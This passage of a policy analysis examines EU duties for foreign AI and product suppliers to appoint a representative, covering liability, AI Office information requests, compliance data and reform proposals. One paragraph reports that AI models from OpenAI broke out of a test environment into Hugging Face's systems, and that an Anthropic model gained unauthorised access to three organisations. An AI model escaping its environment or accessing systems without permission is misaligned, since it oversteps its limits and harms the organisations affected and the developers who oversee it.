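The AI Act has no counterpart to the medical device rule, but the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 partly makes up for this. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, an injured person can also claim from the importer or the authorised representative, and from a fulfilment service provider if there is neither. The 1985 directive it replaces made importers liable but not representatives.

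For the harms it covers, the Directive is stricter on representatives than medical device law, because a representative can be liable even if the manufacturer met its regulatory duties. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove fault. A representative that agrees to keep an AI provider's file may therefore be liable for a defect it had no means of finding.

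The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. If the AI brake on the ride-on toy fails and a child is hurt, the family could sue the toy maker's representative. If the Austin company's software unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant could not sue under the Directive, because discrimination alone does not count as damage.

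It is uncertain whether the Directive covers general-purpose models. It applies to foreign makers of components and their representatives, so it could apply when a model inside another product causes an injury, but no court has yet decided whether a model counts as a component. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The argument for heavier liability is that it gives representatives a reason to be careful. A representative that risks only a small fine has little reason to do more than file the documents, but one that may have to pay for its client's failures will ask to see the safety tests before it signs and will charge more for a risky product or refuse it. Injured people also gain a defendant they can sue at home.

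Representatives would reply that nobody will accept a mandate on those terms, because an outside firm cannot tell an AI laboratory how to train its model and would struggle to insure against a fault that harmed thousands of people at once. Foreign developers would then have to leave the EU market or ignore the law. Small developers would suffer most, since a large company can appoint its own subsidiary.

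Commercial firms still represent foreign medical device manufacturers despite joint liability, which suggests that this is overstated. But those manufacturers must have enough financial cover for the claims they may face, and the AI Act has no similar requirement for providers. Heavier liability would be more workable if providers had to carry insurance that also covered their representatives. Without that insurance, making a small firm liable would do little for the people the liability is meant to protect, because the firm may be unable to pay their claims.

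### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information". The article also says that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and prepared their documentation, and that it asked extra questions of providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents AI providers for a fee and so benefits if they take the duty to appoint a representative seriously.

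Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that week in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked the companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

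More than thirty companies also received questions about copyright, having either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal enquiries. They are a better test of Article 54 than the leading laboratories, because a contact in the Union is meant to help with firms that ignore informal letters. Euractiv reports that if a firm does not answer the formal request either, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

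Published accounts do not show whether any of these requests went to representatives. Under Article 91, requests go to the provider, but "its representative" may supply the answer. Mätzler's knowledge of what the requests contained suggests that at least some reached representatives, though clients may simply have passed them on.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. During tests that summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting.

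Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since. A representative that keeps the technical file could answer few of these questions, because the facts are in the companies' internal records.

Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups urging the European Council to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The groups point out that the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The unit in charge of the new powers had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

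Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its case may not succeed, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies did not properly assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far.

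## How well duties to have an EU representative have worked

The fullest evidence on Article 4 is in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the implementation of Article 4* (March 2025). It came out more than a year and a half after the Regulation's deadline because the Commission did not want to judge the rule on a single year of findings. Even so, most of the figures are from 2022, the first full year that Article 4 applied.

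The consultancy Deloitte gathered most of the data through surveys and interviews. The Union has about a thousand market surveillance authorities, of which 118 answered. Ten of those do not deal with Article 4 products, so most of the percentages below are out of 108. Germany supplied 25 of the responses, and France and Poland supplied one each. So few businesses replied that Deloitte hired a polling firm to find fifty manufacturers in France and Germany. Two importers and one fulfilment firm answered the survey. No authorised representatives did, so the survey mostly records what inspectors did and thought, and includes nothing from the firms whose role the AI Act borrows.

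### Two very different compliance rates

The authorities reported 29,745 checks specifically on Article 4 in 2022. In 7% of them, the product named no responsible operator. In another 5%, it named one, but the firm was unreachable or denied responsibility. By this measure, nearly nine products in ten complied.

A joint action in the second half of 2023 produced a much worse result. Authorities from eleven Member States examined 215 online offers from businesses outside the Union. They first wrote to the foreign business, usually the manufacturer, to ask who its responsible operator was, and received a name in 43% of cases, or for about 92 offers. They then asked the named operators whether they accepted the role, and received confirmation in 34% of those cases. Only about 31 of the 215 offers, or 14%, could therefore count as compliant.

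Much of the gap comes from which goods the authorities checked. The 2022 checks covered every sales channel, including shops whose stock normally has an importer. The joint action covered only direct online offers from abroad, the trade that Article 4 was mainly meant to reach. For 57% of these offers, the authorities had no name to verify, compared with 7% in the 2022 checks.

The joint action was also a harder test. Inspectors normally check only whether a product names an operator, and it is unclear how often they then contact the firm. Ordinary checks found false details on about 5% of the products that named one. In the joint action, the name was wrong or nobody at the firm replied in two thirds of cases. The 5% figure may therefore be too low.

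The 14% figure may also be too low, because unanswered letters counted as failures. A manufacturer that ignores a letter from a foreign authority might still print the name of a real compliance firm on the box. The sample was also small, and the authorities chose the offers themselves. But even a genuine operator is of little use to an inspector if it does not answer letters. For goods sold directly from abroad, 14% is probably the better guide to how often Article 4 gives an authority someone to talk to.

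### Whether having a contact improves compliance

When authorities find an operator, it usually responds. In the survey, 72% of authorities said operators always or usually answered when contacted about a possibly non-compliant product. Operators that answered did so on time in 75% of cases and cooperated in 73%.

These figures leave out the operators that authorities never found. Several authorities told Deloitte that operators, especially fulfilment firms, are very hard to identify when the product does not name them, and that extra effort to find them usually fails. It is also unclear whether Article 4 caused the good response rate, since a wholesaler in Rotterdam would probably have answered a Dutch inspector before 2021 too. Only a quarter of authorities had noticed any improvement in cooperation since the rule took effect, and nearly all of those called it slight.

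Half of the authorities saw no change in the overall compliance and safety of Article 4 products compared with other products, and another 37% had no opinion. In the authorities' inspections, Article 4 products failed 12% of checks in both 2019 and 2022, while the failure rate for all products fell from 11% to 9%. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because inspectors choose what to inspect and may have become better at picking out bad products. A firm that checks whether a declaration exists could improve safety only indirectly, by making recalls easier or deterring careless manufacturers. The European Commission found no concrete signs of an improvement.

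The rule has at least cost little. About two thirds of authorities saw no change in their costs. The few manufacturers that gave an estimate said Article 4 accounts for 1 to 1.5% of what they spend on complying with EU rules, and Deloitte thought such estimates could be too high.

### The product safety sweeps and the border

The law changed after the period the review covers. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, extended the tasks in Article 4 to consumer products that have no harmonised EU rules. It also requires online listings to name the responsible person in the Union. National authorities have since run two "sweeps", coordinated checks of online listings, to test these requirements.

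*European product act*, Ashton's briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that 68% of listings in the 2025 sweep gave the required information about the responsible person, as did 81% of those on very large platforms. The 2026 sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026), citing the Commission's statement of 7 September, reports that 58% of listings identified the manufacturer, the responsible person and the product. These figures don't show that compliance fell, because the 2026 figure counts only listings that also identified the manufacturer and the product.

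The share of marketplaces that had registered with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, and named a contact for authorities rose from 53% to 91% in a year. Authorities can press 35 marketplaces to comply much more easily than they can press the thousands of sellers who use them. After the 2026 sweep, authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about faulty listings.

The sweeps are more encouraging than the joint action, but they tested a different law and an easier step, which was displaying the right details in a listing. The published results do not show how many of the people named would have accepted responsibility if an inspector had written to them.

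The trend is worse at the border. Ashton reports that customs checked 203 out of every million imports for product compliance in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82 in 2024. The rate fell because shipments grew, with parcels worth up to EUR 150 rising from 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion a year over the same period. If customs picked parcels at random, a seller posting 1,000 unlabelled toys to France in separate parcels in 2024 would have had about an 8% chance that any would be checked.

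Customs officers do not choose parcels to inspect at random, but they cannot target breaches of Article 4 because the customs declaration does not list the responsible operator. An officer has to open the parcel to find out whether there is one. The European Commission acknowledges that this largely prevents effective enforcement at the border, which was a core aim of the rule.

### Data protection representatives

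The closest precedent for services supplied over the internet is the representative that Article 27 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires many foreign companies to appoint.

In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of EUR 525,000 against Locatefamily.com for having no representative in the Union. The website, run from outside the Union, published people's addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge, and people who wanted their details removed had nobody in the Union to contact. The authority also ordered the site to appoint a representative or pay a further EUR 20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to EUR 120,000. The case established that an authority can fine a company solely for having no representative. But the authority had to direct both the order and the fine at a company with no known presence in the Union, which is the difficulty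 that the duty to appoint a representative is meant to address.

Clearview AI is a harder case because its identity was known. The American company collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service for police forces. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it EUR 20 million in 2022, and the Italian authority also ordered it to appoint a representative. The Dutch authority fined it EUR 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the Union, called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

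Italy's dealings with two chatbot makers show how much a company's cooperation depends on what it wants from the European market. When the Italian authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had a representative in the Union but no establishment there. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy, made changes and returned within about a month. In January 2025 the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI's representative may have helped, but the company's paying customers in Europe and its plans to expand there probably mattered more.

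### What carries over to AI

The poor results for online goods are weak evidence about the largest AI developers. In the joint action, authorities mostly failed at finding and confirming a responsible firm, but they can find OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without Article 54 of the AI Act. For these companies, the representative mainly provides a fixed legal address and keeps the technical file. The difficulty is getting complete and accurate answers. Article 4's record is of little help there, because inspectors reported whether operators replied and cooperated, and the replies concerned much simpler products.

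A well-known laboratory with no business in Europe, such as the one in Hangzhou, is in a position more like Clearview's. It might still appoint a representative if firms building on its model asked for one.

The 14% figure is most relevant to small foreign suppliers of high-risk AI systems. Like online sellers, they may be numerous, little known to the authorities and able to serve customers without setting up in the Union. The AI Act also has no default operator or border check to catch them.

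There is also reason to expect foreign AI providers to comply better than toy sellers, because professional buyers could do some of the checking that customs cannot. Parents rarely ask who the responsible operator for a toy is, but an employer buying recruitment software from the company in Austin is more likely to have a lawyer read the contract, and has its own duties under the AI Act. We can only guess how many buyers will check, and a small employer paying for a cheap subscription by card may check as little as a parent does.

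The AI Act also sets up a registration system for high-risk systems, which authorities did not have for goods. A Danish authority could write to each representative listed there, repeating the second step of the joint action without ordering products or opening parcels. This would expose false names. It would not find suppliers that never registered, so the authority would also have to search for tools on sale to employers in Denmark and write to their makers. Doing both in the first year after December 2027 would show fairly cheaply whether the AI rules have the same weakness as Article 4.

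### Proposed repairs

Several proposals would address the false and missing names. In April 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU lawmaking, adopted an evaluation of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Ashton reports that the committee blamed weak enforcement more than the rules themselves. It recommended stronger checks on authorised representatives, with minimum quality criteria and a public database.

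A database would help most if representatives had to confirm each mandate themselves, because a seller could then no longer copy a stranger's address onto a label. Minimum criteria would also partly define the requirement of "appropriate means", which is currently undefined. The same idea would suit AI well, where a representative must judge far more than whether a document exists. But vetting costs money, and strict criteria would raise fees for small developers.

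Another proposal is to make online marketplaces responsible. When the Commission's reviewers asked authorities which other businesses should have a role under Article 4, 14 of the 25 that made concrete suggestions named marketplaces. In its *Checklist EU Product Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for marketplaces to be liable where no manufacturer, importer or representative in the Union exists, can be found or takes sufficient action. BEUC also wants the duty to name an operator to cover all products. By its count, the duty covers only 20 of 71 harmonised product categories. BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* repeats the call for platforms to be the operator of last resort.

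The practical argument for this is that a marketplace can refuse a listing before anyone buys the product and is large enough to be worth fining. *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) reports that the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu EUR 200 million in May 2026 over failings linked to products such as dangerous baby toys. However, a marketplace with millions of listings cannot test each product, and the EU's Digital Services Act deliberately does not make it liable for everything others sell on it.

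For AI, the nearest equivalents are app stores and model hubs. Either could reasonably check that a developer has a confirmed representative, which is much easier than assessing a model's risks. But such checks would not affect the Austin company if it sells its software from its own website.

The Commission planned to take up many of these ideas in a European Product Act, which would revise the Market Surveillance Regulation and other product laws. In September, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) reported on a leaked draft that the Commission intended to publish on 6 October. It is unclear whether the Commission kept to that date, and a formal proposal could differ from the draft.

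Under the draft as Tanti describes it, an operator in the Union would be legally responsible when an imported product fails to meet European standards. If the manufacturer is abroad, that operator would be an importer or an authorised representative. This would be a large change from Article 4, which leaves the manufacturer responsible for compliance. Marketplaces would have to verify that each product has a digital record of its identity and compliance, or another record identifying the manufacturer. They would also have to keep illegal products from reappearing after removal, and could become legally responsible if they failed in these duties.

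The draft also includes a fee on imports to pay for checks, higher for individual parcels than for bulk shipments. Kroet adds that customs would get new digital tools to spot non-compliant goods. Under a separate customs reform that the Commission proposed in 2023, customs would have to receive the name of the responsible operator before releasing goods. Together these measures could deal with much of the border problem, though only for goods.

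The Commission must complete a full evaluation of the Market Surveillance Regulation, including Article 4, by the end of 2026, but oddly it scheduled this for after the proposal to replace the rules. If the draft's stricter liability becomes law, legislators will have made representatives liable for much more before anyone has asked a meaningful number of them how they do the job.

Legislators are also under pressure to loosen such duties. EU packaging law requires producers to appoint a representative in every EU country where they sell. Packaging Europe's *EU Parliament votes to exempt small businesses from representative rules until 2035* (2026) reports that Parliament voted in October 2026 to exempt small and micro-businesses until 2035. The AI Act's duty is less burdensome, because one representative can serve for the whole EU. But a similar exemption for small AI suppliers would remove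 the duty from the firms that authorities have the most trouble finding.

The Commission is still proposing duties to appoint a representative in other fields. On 11 November 2026 it proposed a new regulation on consumer enforcement, alongside its proposed Digital Fairness Act on manipulative online sales practices. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), companies outside the Union would have to appoint a legal representative there to cooperate with authorities. The Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. At present it can only help national authorities coordinate.

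If Parliament and the Council agree, a foreign company selling chatbot subscriptions to European consumers would probably need this representative in addition to those required by data protection law and the AI Act. One firm might be able to fill all three roles, which would reduce costs and give authorities a single address. But a false address or an unresponsive firm could then obstruct three sets of authorities at once.
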